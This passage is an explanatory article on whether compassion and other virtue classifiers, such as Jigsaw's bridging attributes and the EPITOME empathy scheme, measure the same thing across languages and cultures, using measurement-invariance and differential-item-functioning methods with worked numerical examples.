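# Do classifiers for compassion and other virtues measure the same thing across cultures?

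## What compassion classifiers are and how they produce a score

A compassion classifier is a computer model that gives a piece of text a numerical score for how much compassion it shows. It is one type of virtue classifier, a model that scores text for a prosocial quality such as compassion, respect or curiosity. Online platforms can use the scores to decide which comments readers see first, and AI developers can use them to train chatbots. The best-documented of these classifiers were trained on English text. A score may not mean the same thing in another language, dialect or culture, which matters in practice once engineers build a feed or a chatbot to raise the score.

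An English speaker might write "I am so sorry for your loss" to someone whose father has died. A Persian speaker might use a formula that translates as "I hope this is your last sorrow." *I hope this is your last sorrow*, a study of colloquial Persian named after the phrase, distinguished 20 condolence strategies and six sociocultural variables that influence them. The English message names the writer's own feeling, while the Persian one expresses a wish about the future without naming the writer's feelings. Suppose a classifier gives the English message 0.9 and the Persian message 0.6 (both numbers are invented). We can't tell from the scores alone whether the Persian message expresses less compassion or whether both express the same amount and the classifier detects it less well in one of them.

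People in different cultures also expect different things of a condolence. *English vs. Japanese Condolences* (2017) reports that Japanese speakers feel a greater responsibility than English speakers to share in the mourning. A difference between two scores could therefore come from the messages, from the standard people apply to them, or from the classifier itself, which has several parts.

### From a written definition to a number

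In April 2024, Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released experimental scores for "bridging attributes", which are qualities thought to help people talk across divides, such as compassion. The scores were available through Perspective API, a free online service better known for rating how toxic a comment is.

Each attribute starts from a written definition, and compassion has three. *Bridging Comments Benchmark Dataset* (Wheelock, Friedman and colleagues), a public collection of 11,973 comments from news sites, defines it as "expressions of care and concern for others", adds an understanding of other people's feelings or viewpoint, and mentions condolences by name. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the same dataset, uses a shorter definition in which the comment "identifies with or shows concern, compassion, or support for" the feelings of others.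 This definition uses the word "compassion" to define compassion. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the live service's definition, which matches the one in *Annotator in the Loop* except that "empathy" replaces "compassion".

These small differences in wording could change labels. A fair summary of an opponent's viewpoint, written without warmth, fits the dataset page's wording but probably fails the other two. The Persian wish clearly fits the dataset page's wording because it is a condolence. Under the other wordings, a labeller has to decide whether a hope about the future shows concern for someone's feelings.

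The label has no settled name. On the dataset page, Wheelock and colleagues call it "empathy" when they describe the labelling and "compassion" when they define it. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues also use "empathy" in their table of agreement scores. They report that the labellers were divided about what the category covered: some might take compassion to mean perspective-taking and others to mean having empathy, which itself has one side concerned with thoughts and another with feelings.

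The neighbouring attributes are also loosely defined, to varying degrees. Curiosity covers attempts to clarify, or follow-up questions that help the writer understand a person or topic better. Reasoning covers specific or well-argued points that add to the understanding of a topic without disrespect or provocation. The dataset page defines respect as deference, appreciation, or an acknowledgement of "the validity of another person", whereas the paper defines it as courtesy towards views that differ from the writer's own. Thanking a friend who agrees with you fits the first definition but apparently not the second. However, one of the paper's examples of respect is a comment that thanks someone for supplying a term and involves no disagreement.

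Next, people called annotators read comments and tag them. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) includes Jigsaw's model card, a developer's fact sheet, for three early attributes (constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories). Three to ten annotators read each comment and decide whether it has the attribute. The comment's label is the share of annotators who tagged it, so six tags out of ten give 0.6.

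The label is a rough measurement of a single comment. With three annotators, it can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1. If 60 percent of all possible annotators would tag a comment, then about 22 percent of the time three drawn at random will all tag it, and about 6 percent of the time none of them will. Much of this noise averages out over thousands of comments, so a model trained to match the labels as closely as possible estimates the share of the annotator pool that would tag a comment like the one it is scoring.

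Jigsaw's engineers started from an encoder-only version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. This version converts text into numbers and does not write text. They fine-tuned it on the labelled comments, changing only a small part of the model. The classifier takes new text and returns a score between 0 and 1. In the model card, Jigsaw gives the example of "What did you mean by that?", which might score 0.8 for seeking understanding. Jigsaw explains this score as an 80 percent likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment that way.

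Jigsaw tested the three models on labelled comments it had held back and reported the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen comment with the quality scores higher than a randomly chosen comment without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results were 0.857 for constructiveness (which the card defines in the same words that the dataset page uses for reasoning), 0.873 for curiosity and 0.957 for personal stories. The higher result for personal stories is not surprising, because they usually contain "I" and a past tense.

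The card has no figure for compassion. In a footnote, Saltz and colleagues explain that they also explored compassion, nuance, similarity and respect, and chose the three attributes with the highest AUC for their comment-ranking experiment. The AUC for compassion at that stage must therefore have been no higher than 0.857.

Even a good AUC would not confirm that 80 percent of readers perceive the quality when the score is 0.8. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) argues that Perspective's toxicity score cannot be read this way. According to the paper, Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial dataset, half toxic and half not, and they match neither how common toxicity is nor how far annotators agree. The bridging attributes come from the same service and may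 share the problem, though the documentation the paper cites concerns toxicity.

### Other ways to score compassion

Psychologists and computer scientists have built a more detailed scheme for replies to people in distress. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, call it EPITOME, and it grades a reply three times, each time from 0 (absent) through 1 (weak) to 2 (strong):

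- *Emotional reactions* are expressions of warmth, compassion or concern.
- *Interpretations* communicate an understanding of what the other person feels or has been through.
- *Explorations* ask about feelings and experiences that the person has not mentioned.

In the worked examples, every reply is to someone who writes that an anxiety attack is about to start. "Everything will be fine" scores 1 for emotional reactions because it only alludes to concern, while "I feel really sad for you" scores 2 because it names the emotion. "I understand how you feel" counts as a weak interpretation and "This must be terrifying" as a strong one. A reply that only gives advice, such as a suggestion to talk to friends, scores 0 on all three scales. Eight crowdworkers, each trained by phone and on practice posts, graded 10,143 pairs of posts and replies. Models trained on their grades were about 80 percent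 accurate. These models take both the post and the reply as input, whereas Perspective scores a comment by itself.

Under the rule for emotional reactions, the condolence "I am so sorry for your loss" should get 2 because it names a feeling. "I hope this is your last sorrow" should get 1 if the rule is read literally, because it alludes to concern without stating it. This is one interpretation of the rubric, and Persian annotators might well disagree. But if it is right, the definition itself can create a gap between the languages, which even faultless annotators and a perfect model would reproduce.

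Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) applied the scheme to other languages in *Found in Translation*. They translated chatbot replies from 30 languages, including Persian, into English and ran classifiers trained on EPITOME's Reddit data on the translations. For ten of the languages, they had native speakers check that the translations kept the information in factual answers. They left checking whether the translations preserved empathy to future work, because they could not easily find annotators with clinical training in so many languages.

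Other researchers skip the training step and prompt a general language model to act as judge. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) adapts two of EPITOME's scales, emotional reactions and interpretations, into a prompt that a model applies to comments on a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The prompt in *ProSocialAlign* (2025) defines a single quality, "sensitivity", as a mixture of emotional awareness, compassion, kindness and attunement to feelings, and requires a number from 0 to 1 with three decimals. With no annotators, the standard comes from a few lines of instruction and whatever the model absorbed in its own training. The scores also measure different quantities, even though they share a scale. A Jigsaw score of 0.8 is meant to be the likelihood that a reader sees the quality at all, while 0.8 in *ProSocialAlign*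 is a degree of sensitivity, in a band that the prompt labels "high sensitivity".

Other classifiers detect prosocial messages in online game chat, where a message may be three or four words long and whether it is kind may depend on what has just happened in the match.

Reward models are less closely related to compassion classifiers. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers then train the chatbot to make that score as high as possible. The reward model itself is usually trained on preference data, in which people see several replies and pick or rate the best. Compassion can affect the score even if nobody has defined it. Kyrychenko and colleagues estimated how strongly compassion was associated with the ratings that 1,394 people from 74 countries gave to chatbot replies in English-language conversations. With the other attributes held constant, a rise of 0.1 in Perspective's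 compassion score went with a rating about 1.9 percent higher. The same rise for reasoning and nuance, which they combined, went with a rating about 24 percent higher. A reward model trained on ratings like these would mostly measure things other than compassion, so findings about how general reward models behave across cultures apply only partly to compassion classifiers.

### What the number could be a measure of

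A score of 0.9 for the English condolence invites at least three interpretations, and published work uses all of them.

A compassion score could describe the writer, as evidence that a compassionate person wrote the message. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, compared 18 tasks from nine English datasets and noted that some research treats empathy as a lasting trait of the writer, or as a passing state. In one of the datasets, people wrote about their reactions to news stories, and the labels come from their answers to a questionnaire about their own feelings. Conventional condolences are poor evidence of either the trait or the state, because a person who feels nothing can still write them.

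The score could instead measure the compassion that the text expresses, as EPITOME's does. In a footnote, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that expressed empathy may differ from the empathy that the distressed person perceives. They chose to measure expressed empathy because asking people in crisis to rate the replies is difficult and ethically risky, and because psychotherapy research has found a strong correlation between expressed empathy and good outcomes.

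The score could also describe a reader's perception, which is the only interpretation that Jigsaw's model card supports. It says that a higher score means a greater likelihood that a reader would perceive the attribute. The general description in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* likewise refers to "perceived impact". Other descriptions leave out the reader. A news report on the launch, reposted by beSpacific, describes the scores as the likelihood that posts contain good content, and Kyrychenko and colleagues describe them as the probability that a reply "exhibited" the attributes. Within one country, this omission may do little harm, because labelers and readers will often agree. Across cultures, it hides a problem, because the likelihood that "a reader" perceives compassion is undefined until someone specifies the reader.

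A classifier's score for a message depends on who labeled its training data. Suppose 90 percent of Persian speakers perceive compassion in "I hope this is your last sorrow", but only 40 percent of people who first meet it in English translation do. A classifier trained on the newcomers' labels should score the message about 0.4. One trained on an even mixture of labels from both groups should score it 0.65, which describes neither group and looks the same as mild agreement across both. The closest real example is the bridging dataset, whose annotators were seven people based in the United States.

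Mixing up the interpretations has a measurable downside even within one language. Lahnala and colleagues trained a model on one empathy task, trained it further on a second, and compared it with a model trained only on the second, for every pair among 18 tasks. Training on the first task often did not improve performance on the second, as it should have if all the tasks measured one quality. How finely a task's creators had defined empathy, and how directly their labels matched that definition, predicted the benefit better than the similarity of the texts or the amount of data. All nine datasets were in English, so the study did not test the effects of translation or culture, but it shows that two scores called "empathy" can diverge even without them.

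### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, and have terms for it. A construct is a quality that a measure is meant to capture but that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, anxiety or compassion. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of its construct. Hartmann and colleagues credit the idea to a 1955 article by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, and divide the work of measuring a construct into two steps. Researchers first turn a broad and contested notion into an explicit definition and then turn that definition into an instrument, and they can make mistakes at either step.

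The toxicity classifier went wrong at the second of these. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let annotators tag a comment that met either condition. The model therefore learned from labels that did not match the published definition, and testing it against those same labels could not have revealed the mismatch. Hartmann and colleagues point out that when a classifier agrees with labels from its own annotation scheme, the agreement shows that it follows the scheme but does not validate the construct. Jigsaw's AUC figures for the early bridging attributes have this limit, because the same process produced the labels for both the training comments and the held-back comments. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, who worked hard to raise agreement among annotators, say that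 agreement statistics also give no insight into whether the concepts themselves are valid.

Better evidence that a score measures compassion would come from outside the labels. For example, people who receive high-scoring messages should report that they felt cared for, and the score should rise more for concern than for mere politeness. If all the senders and recipients studied are American, this evidence supports the score for messages between Americans but doesn't show whether it works for the Persian condolence.

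Researchers will not test Perspective API in this way, because Jigsaw is closing it. The company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with migration. Researchers will then be unable to rerun earlier results, which matters because Jigsaw changed its models without always announcing it. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, unchanged, with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues have saved toxicity-related scores for 5.9 million snippets of text as a fixed record. They reviewed the main alternatives and found none with both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures and where the measure stops applying. Those alternatives also target harmful content, so they would not replace Perspective's compassion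 score.

Someone who wants compassion scores in 2027 has two obvious options. One is to train a new model on the bridging dataset, which its owners archived in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The new model would inherit the judgements of the seven annotators along with their comments. The other is to prompt a language model with a definition. Hartmann and colleagues observe that promptable safety classifiers let whoever writes the prompt choose the definition, and the same would be true of compassion classifiers. For example, someone who writes a prompt asking for "warm, considerate" replies has already taken a position on how a condolence should sound.

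## How statisticians test whether a measure means the same in two groups

Psychologists face the problem of the two condolences whenever they give a questionnaire or an ability test to two groups. If one group averages lower, its members may have less of the trait being measured, or the questions may work differently for them. Comparing the groups is safe only if the measure has measurement invariance, which means that people or texts with the same level of the construct get the same distribution of scores whatever their group.

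Most tests of whether a measure means the same in two groups assume an instrument with several questions. A compassion classifier gives one number per text, so researchers can use some of these tests only if they collect more data than the classifier supplies.

### The definition

The standard definition is the one that Meredith (1993) gave in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, his presidential address to the Psychometric Society, where he credited it to a 1989 paper by G. J. Mellenbergh. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper against giving human psychological tests to language models, write it in roughly this form:

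F(x | ξ, g) = F(x | ξ)

Here x is the observed score, ξ (xi) is the true level of the construct, and g is the group. The vertical bar means "given", and F is the probability of a score of x or lower. In words, once you know how compassionate a text is, knowing its language doesn't help you predict its score.

The definition doesn't require the two groups to score the same. If the Persian messages in a collection express less compassion than the English ones, an invariant classifier will give them a lower average score. In their review *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) warn against confusing comparable scores with equal ones. They add that without invariance, a difference in averages may not reflect a real difference between the groups, and equal averages may hide one.

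A finding of invariance also applies only to the groups compared. Meredith notes that a test could be invariant between men and women but not across groups defined by both sex and age. Likewise, a classifier could treat English and Persian alike on average but still treat Persian speakers in Iran differently from those in Afghanistan.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe ξ. Statisticians therefore need a model that links it to things they can observe.

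### The factor model, with invented numbers

The usual choice is the factor model, which in its simplest form is a straight line plus noise:

x = τ + λξ + ε

The intercept τ (tau) is the score expected when the construct is at zero. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the score rises when the construct rises by one unit. The residual ε (epsilon) is everything else that moves the score, such as an odd turn of phrase. A questionnaire has one such equation for each item, with its own intercept and loading.

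Suppose that a classifier gives texts from group A an expected score of 0.10 + 0.80ξ and texts from group B an expected score of 0.00 + 0.80ξ, where ξ is the text's level of compassion, from 0 to 1. Only the intercept differs. A text with ξ = 0.6 should score 0.58 if it comes from A and 0.48 if it comes from B. A platform that promotes comments scoring above 0.5 will promote the first and not the second, although they are equally compassionate. Texts from A need a ξ above 0.5 to exceed the cut-off, while texts from B need a ξ above 0.625.

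The same intercept gap can reverse a comparison of averages. If ξ averages 0.5 in A and 0.6 in B, B's texts are more compassionate on average, but their average score is 0.48, lower than A's 0.50.

Suppose instead that B's texts get 0.10 + 0.50ξ, so only the loading differs. The gap between equally compassionate texts is then 0.06 at ξ = 0.2 and 0.27 at ξ = 0.9, and a text from B needs ξ = 0.8 to reach the 0.5 cut-off. The error is largest for the most compassionate texts, which are the ones a compassion ranking is supposed to find. Adding the same amount to every score from B can't fix this. Adding 0.15, for example, would overcorrect the least compassionate texts and undercorrect the most compassionate ones.

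In both cases, a higher ξ always brings a higher expected score within group B, so the scores rank B's texts correctly, apart from noise. A researcher who looked only at B would not notice a problem.

### Four levels of invariance

Statisticians break invariance into levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one before. The table follows the summary by Leitgöb and colleagues.

| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers may compare |
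|---|---|---|
| Configural | The pattern: the same items reflect the same construct | The pattern only, no numbers |
| Metric | The pattern and the loadings | How the construct relates to other things |
| Scalar | The pattern, loadings and intercepts | Those relations, and group averages of the construct |
| Strict | All of these and the size of the residuals | The same as for scalar |

Comparing how scores relate to other variables in two groups requires equal loadings. In the earlier example, the loadings were 0.80 in group A and 0.50 in group B. If compassion comforts recipients equally in both groups, so that a one-unit rise in ξ raises their comfort by one point, then, ignoring noise, a one-unit rise in the score goes with 1.25 points of comfort in A and 2 points in B. To a researcher who can see only the scores, it would seem that compassion mattered more to people in B, when the classifier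 just responds to it less there.

The strict level adds nothing to the last column, and Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied studies don't test it. But Wu, Li and Zumbo call it a necessary condition for comparing constructs across countries. Meredith argued for it because, when an employer or a university selects people by score, larger residuals in one group give equally qualified people different chances of getting in.

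For example, suppose the expected score is 0.10 + 0.80ξ in both groups, the residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 in group A and 0.15 in group B, and the cut-off is 0.7. A middling text with ξ = 0.5 almost never passes if it comes from A, but passes about 9 percent of the time if it comes from B. A warm text with ξ = 0.8 passes 79 percent of the time from A and 61 percent from B. Texts with the same ξ get the same average score in both groups, yet more of B's warm texts fail and more of its middling ones pass. A classifier trained mostly on English could easily be noisier in other languages.

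### Testing the levels

Researchers usually test the levels in order with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which fits the factor model to all the groups at once. They begin with a model in which each group may have its own loadings and intercepts. If it fits acceptably and the standardised loadings are above roughly 0.3 or 0.4, they accept configural invariance. They then refit the model with the loadings forced to be equal across groups, and again with the intercepts forced to be equal too. Each model is "nested" in the one before it, meaning it is the same model with extra constraints. Adding constraints can never improve the fit, so researchers check how much worse it becomes at each step.

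The older measure of fit is the chi-square statistic, which gets larger the worse a model fits the means and correlations in the data. Meredith applied it to the results of 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men aged about 53, using a model with three underlying abilities. When he let the sexes differ in their average scores on particular tests beyond what those abilities accounted for, chi-square was 143.27 on 129 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of ways the data could have contradicted the model), which is an acceptable fit. When he required the three abilities to account for every sex difference in average scores, it rose to 191.05 on 137. An increase of about 48 for eight extra constraints is far above 15.5, the usual 5 percent threshold. So on some of the tests, women and men with the same underlying abilities had different expected scores. Meredith thought the gap on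 a test of general information was "almost surely" due to the men in this sample having had more education.

The chi-square statistic depends on sample size. A discrepancy that adds 4 to the statistic with 400 respondents adds about 40 with 4,000, so in a large international survey even trivial differences between groups can make the stricter model fail the test. Researchers therefore also look at the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how far the model improves on a baseline in which the items are unrelated, with 1 as the best value. By convention, they accept the stricter model if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01.

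That threshold comes from simulations and doesn't measure harm. The CFI describes the questionnaire as a whole, so one badly biased item among twenty may hardly change it. A fall of 0.01 also doesn't show how many texts would land on the wrong side of a cut-off. The first step can go wrong too, because if the starting model is wrong, comparing it with more constrained versions of itself won't reveal the mistake. *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* (2016) argues that the factor-analytic tradition encouraged researchers to neglect testing their models.

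When a classifier gives each text a single score, a lower intercept in group B and a lower average level of compassion in group B produce the same data. Using several items helps because a real difference in compassion should change every item's average in proportion to its loading. Suppose three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If B's texts are on average 0.1 less compassionate, the item averages should fall by 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. If they fall by 0.18, 0.06 and 0.04 instead, the first item is not working the same way in both groups.

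But suppose that B's texts are just as compassionate as A's, and a bias shared by all three items lowers B's scores on them by 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. The data are the same as if the difference were real, so the questionnaire passes the scalar test and the researcher reports that group B is less compassionate. Such a bias is plausible for a classifier, because the same annotators may have labelled every attribute in the training data, and the same underlying language model may work better in one of the languages.

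### Differential item functioning

Researchers in a parallel tradition, developed mostly in educational testing, examine one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when members of two groups who have the same level of the construct tend to answer it differently. If the difference is the same at every level, the DIF is uniform and corresponds to unequal intercepts. If the difference changes with the level, the DIF is non-uniform and corresponds to unequal loadings. In the numerical example above, the item shows uniform DIF when group B's equation is 0.00 + 0.80ξ and non-uniform DIF when it is 0.10 + 0.50ξ.

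Statisticians commonly use three methods to test whether a measure means the same in two groups. The simplest is the Mantel-Haenszel method, which requires little more than counting. Suppose readers answer yes or no to whether each message shows concern, and a researcher has sorted the messages into a less compassionate set and a more compassionate set, each with 100 messages from each group.

| Set | Group A, "yes" | Group B, "yes" | Odds in A divided by odds in B |
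|---|---|---|---|
| Less compassionate | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 2.25 |
| More compassionate | 80 of 100 | 64 of 100 | 2.25 |

The odds are the number of yes answers divided by the number of no answers, so in the top row they are 20/80 for A and 10/90 for B. The method pools the odds ratios from all the sets into one. A pooled ratio of 1 would indicate no DIF, and here it is 2.25, in favour of group A. However, large biases in opposite directions can cancel out when pooled. If group B had got 90 yes answers in the more compassionate set, the ratio there would have been 0.44, in B's favour, and the pooled ratio would have been exactly 1.

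Logistic regression can detect both patterns. It models the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁M + β₂G + β₃(M × G)

In this equation, p is the probability of a yes, M is the matching variable (the researcher's stand-in for the construct), and G is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The DIF is uniform if β₂ differs from zero and β₃ doesn't, and non-uniform if β₃ differs from zero. If M is 0 for the less compassionate set and 1 for the other, the counts in the table give a β₂ of −0.81 and a β₃ of zero. In the version where the biases cancel, β₂ is still −0.81 but β₃ is 1.62, so the regression detects non-uniform DIF that the pooled ratio missed. Researchers test the coefficients as they test the levels of invariance, by comparing nested models with and without them.

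Item response theory estimates the construct from the whole set of answers, so it doesn't need a ready-made matching variable. In one common version, the probability of a yes is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ (theta) is the level of the construct. The difficulty b is the level at which yes and no are equally likely, and the discrimination a is how sharply the probability rises around that point. To test an item, researchers fit the model once with the same a and b for both groups and once with separate values, then check whether the separate values fit significantly better. A difference in b alone is uniform DIF, and a difference in a is non-uniform DIF.

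### The matching problem

All three methods compare texts that are supposed to be equally compassionate, so researchers first need a way to decide which texts those are. In educational testing, they usually match people by their total score on the test being examined. This works if most of the items are fair, because the few biased ones stand out. But if every item is biased in the same direction, the total score is too, and the comparison doesn't reveal the bias.

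Matching texts on a biased score can hide the bias a researcher is testing for. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a classifier gives A's texts 0.10 + 0.80ξ and B's texts 0.00 + 0.80ξ. To check it for bias, a researcher matches texts on a second classifier's scores, but that classifier was trained on the same annotators' labels and has the same bias. A text from A that scores 0.58 on the second classifier has a true level (ξ) of 0.6, while a text from B with the same score has a true level of 0.725. The first classifier also gives both texts 0.58, so the researcher finds no DIF.

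A faulty matching variable can also make a fair classifier look biased. If the researcher uses the same pair of texts to test a classifier that scores texts from both groups as 0.10 + 0.80ξ, the text from A gets 0.58 and the text from B gets 0.68. The classifier then appears to favour group B.

William Meredith and Roger Millsap wrote two papers on detecting measurement bias. *On the Misuse of Manifest Variables in the Detection of Measurement Bias* (Meredith and Millsap, 1992) studies the use of an observed variable in place of the unobservable construct. *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* (Millsap and Meredith, 1992) concludes that this substitution works only under restrictive conditions. Meredith and Millsap wrote that investigations relying only on observed measures are "not, in general, diagnostic" of bias or of its absence.

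A DIF test therefore needs a matching variable free of the bias being tested for. Researchers can't establish that from the data alone; they need to know how the variable was produced. Researchers adapting the test to a classifier might, for example, match English and Persian condolences on ratings by bilingual readers. Those ratings are independent of the classifier, but they would still mislead if the readers had absorbed an English speaker's idea of how concern should sound.

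### When only some items fail

Leitgöb and colleagues report that survey data rarely support full invariance. Researchers usually fall back on partial invariance, letting the parameters of faulty items differ between groups while holding the others equal. Under a common rule, they can compare group averages if at least two items have equal loadings and intercepts. A few studies found partial invariance insufficient for this, but a detailed 2019 simulation found it sufficient under various conditions.

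*Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) shows where the fallback helps and where it doesn't. It analysed 2,617 survey responses from users of a dating platform about AI agents that chat with matches on a user's behalf. Of these responses, 2,385 were on a Russian form and 232 on an English one. Four of the seven items measured willingness to send such an agent, and three measured willingness to deal with someone else's.

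Tests based on item response theory found differential item functioning between the languages in two items, both about dealing with other people's agents. At the same overall willingness, people who used the English form were more likely to pick the lowest answers, such as "weird – only want a real person". Leshchikova and colleagues then let these two items differ by language. Their main result, how much more willing someone must be to engage with another person's agent than to send their own, went from 0.71 to 0.69 standard deviations, and the correlation between the two kinds of willingness stayed at 0.92.

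These results were fairly safe because they describe the pooled sample, which is 91 percent Russian, and don't compare the languages. The comparison between languages did change. With all items held equal across languages, the English group's willingness to deal with other people's agents was 0.07 standard deviations above the Russian group's, with an interval that included zero. When the two items were allowed to differ, it was 0.20 above. The English speakers' greater readiness to choose the harshest answer had hidden most of their higher willingness. The new figure is fragile because it depends on the only one of the three items on this side that was still held equal, and the usual rule requires more than one.

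Leshchikova and colleagues suggest that norms about what counts as strange or polite vary more between cultures than judgements about saving time do. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because English speakers chose their own form and the translated answers may carry a different emotional weight. If they are right, compassion scores would be harder to compare between cultures, because they depend heavily on norms about how to behave towards other people.

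Other methods allow small differences between groups in every parameter. In Bayesian approximate invariance, researchers treat these differences as draws from a narrow distribution around zero. In the alignment method, they look for the solution in which most parameters are nearly equal and a few differ a lot. Both methods assume a particular pattern of bias. Leitgöb and colleagues advise caution with the Bayesian method when differences are large or systematic, because it pulls the deviating items towards the average and distorts the others.

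Partial invariance can't rescue a lone classifier score. If the only item fails, there are no others to fall back on.

### Is the standard too strict?

Since few international questionnaires pass the scalar test, some social scientists have concluded that the test is the problem. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) call non-invariance "an overstated problem with misconceived causes". They study values across countries, where averages can be very far apart. They argue that non-invariance is *inconclusive*, because much of it arises mathematically from scales with a fixed top and bottom, regardless of how respondents understand the questions. They also consider it *inconsequential*, because their measures relate to other variables as theory predicts despite failing the tests.

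On a yes-or-no question, the variance of the answers is the share of yeses times the share of noes. If half the people in a country say yes, the variance is 0.25, and if 95 percent say yes, it is less than 0.05. When almost everyone gives the same answer, answers to different questions can't vary together much, so the loadings can shrink even if everyone reads the question the same way.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that key parts of this argument are conceptually and statistically wrong. Welzel and colleagues treat their values as formative, meaning that the answers make up the construct, as income and education might make up an index of social status. A factor model assumes a reflective measure, in which the construct causes the answers, as a fever causes several symptoms. The parts of a formative index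 needn't correlate, so a factor model is the wrong test for them. Meuleman and colleagues object, among other things, that Welzel's team gave too little theoretical reason for treating the values as formative and didn't discuss how much harder this makes validation.

Meuleman and colleagues respond to the arithmetic argument by pointing to factor models for ordered categories, which allow for answers piling up at the end of a scale. They also object to relying on outside variables, because comparing a measure's relationships with those variables across countries already assumes that the measures are comparable. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) agree with Welzel's team that relying narrowly on any single tool is a mistake, but they don't accept that theoretically expected correlations should take priority over invariance tests.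 In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) maintain their position and offer a mathematical proof that unequal averages on closed scales produce non-invariance.

Both sides have a point about the arithmetic, which also applies to classifiers because their scores stop at 0 and 1 too. Suppose a classifier follows the same curve for everybody, 2ξ − ξ², which flattens near the top. It is invariant under Meredith's definition, since the expected score depends only on ξ and the noise can be the same for everyone. Group A's texts lie between ξ = 0.2 and 0.4, where the score rises from 0.36 to 0.64. Group B's lie between 0.6 and 0.8, where it rises from 0.84 to 0.96. A researcher who fits straight lines will find a loading of 1.4 in A and 0.6 in B and report a bias that doesn't exist. Welzel and colleagues worry about this kind of false alarm. Meuleman and colleagues recommend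 using a model with the right curve, which removes it.

The second claim, that non-invariance is harmless, doesn't apply to a classifier that makes decisions about individual texts. Subtracting 0.10 from every score in group B leaves every correlation within B unchanged, but a cut-off of 0.5 still rejects B's text with ξ = 0.6 and accepts A's. Correlations with outside measures are useful evidence that a score tracks compassion within a group, but they can barely detect a constant penalty.

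*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025), a later paper on Welzel's side of the argument, makes a similar distinction. It traces invariance testing to worries about fairness when institutions select individuals, and considers it rarely appropriate for research that compares societies. Ranking comments by score is much closer to selecting individuals than to comparing societies.

### Which uses need which level

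How much invariance a compassion score needs depends on how people use it. Sorting comments that are all in Persian requires no invariance with English, only a score that rises with compassion among the Persian comments. Researchers need metric invariance to study whether compassion is linked to, say, longer conversations equally strongly in two languages. A developer who trains one chatbot on rewards from both languages also needs it, because with loadings of 0.80 and 0.50, a 0.1 improvement in compassion raises the reward by 0.08 in one language and 0.05 in the other. A claim that one country's comments are more compassionate on average needs scalar invariance.

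A single ranking or cut-off for several languages also needs at least scalar invariance, and strict invariance if equally compassionate texts are to have equal chances. Even then, two texts with the same score may not be equally compassionate. Sočan (2026) showed in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that two people from different groups with the same total score on a questionnaire have the same expected level of the trait only if the groups also have equal averages and equal reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the trait.

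This happens because part of any unusually high score is luck, and a given high score is likely to contain more luck in a group with a lower average. If the score has a reliability of 0.7 in both groups and the group averages are one standard deviation apart, then by Sočan's formula, the expected levels of two people with the same score, one from each group, differ by 0.3 standard deviations. With a reliability of 0.95, they differ by only 0.05. Developers can't make the average level of compassion the same in two languages, so the practical way to shrink this error is to make the score more reliable.

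Some uses of a measure require only that it rank subjects in the same order in both groups. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) measured the cultural values that language models express when they choose between two defensible actions. They tested twenty models, eleven of which also took the test in Russian. The models kept roughly the same order across languages, topics, assigned roles and randomness settings, but their scores shifted by more than 20 percent of the scale. Someone choosing between those models could therefore rely on the order in either language, but a regulator who set one pass mark for English and Russian could not assume that it was equally demanding in both.

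## Whether compassion is one construct across cultures

A test of invariance assumes that both groups have some amount of the same quality. If Persian and English speakers meant different things by compassion, no classifier could put their condolences on one scale, even if it matched its labels well in each language. Psychologists have mostly studied this question with self-report questionnaires. A classifier scores only what people write to each other, where cultural differences are easier to find.

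### What psychologists mean by compassion

Psychologists don't agree on how to define compassion. Brophy, Emery and colleagues (2024) translated three sets of compassion questionnaires into French in *Validation of the compassionate engagement and action scales*, and they quote several definitions. One treats compassion as an emotion, "the feeling that arises in witnessing another's suffering", which makes the witness want to help. Paul Gilbert's definition treats it as a motivation that combines sensitivity to suffering, in oneself or in others, with a commitment to relieve and prevent it.

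Another research team tried to settle the matter by reviewing the existing definitions and combining them into one with five elements:

- recognizing suffering
- understanding that suffering is universal in human experience
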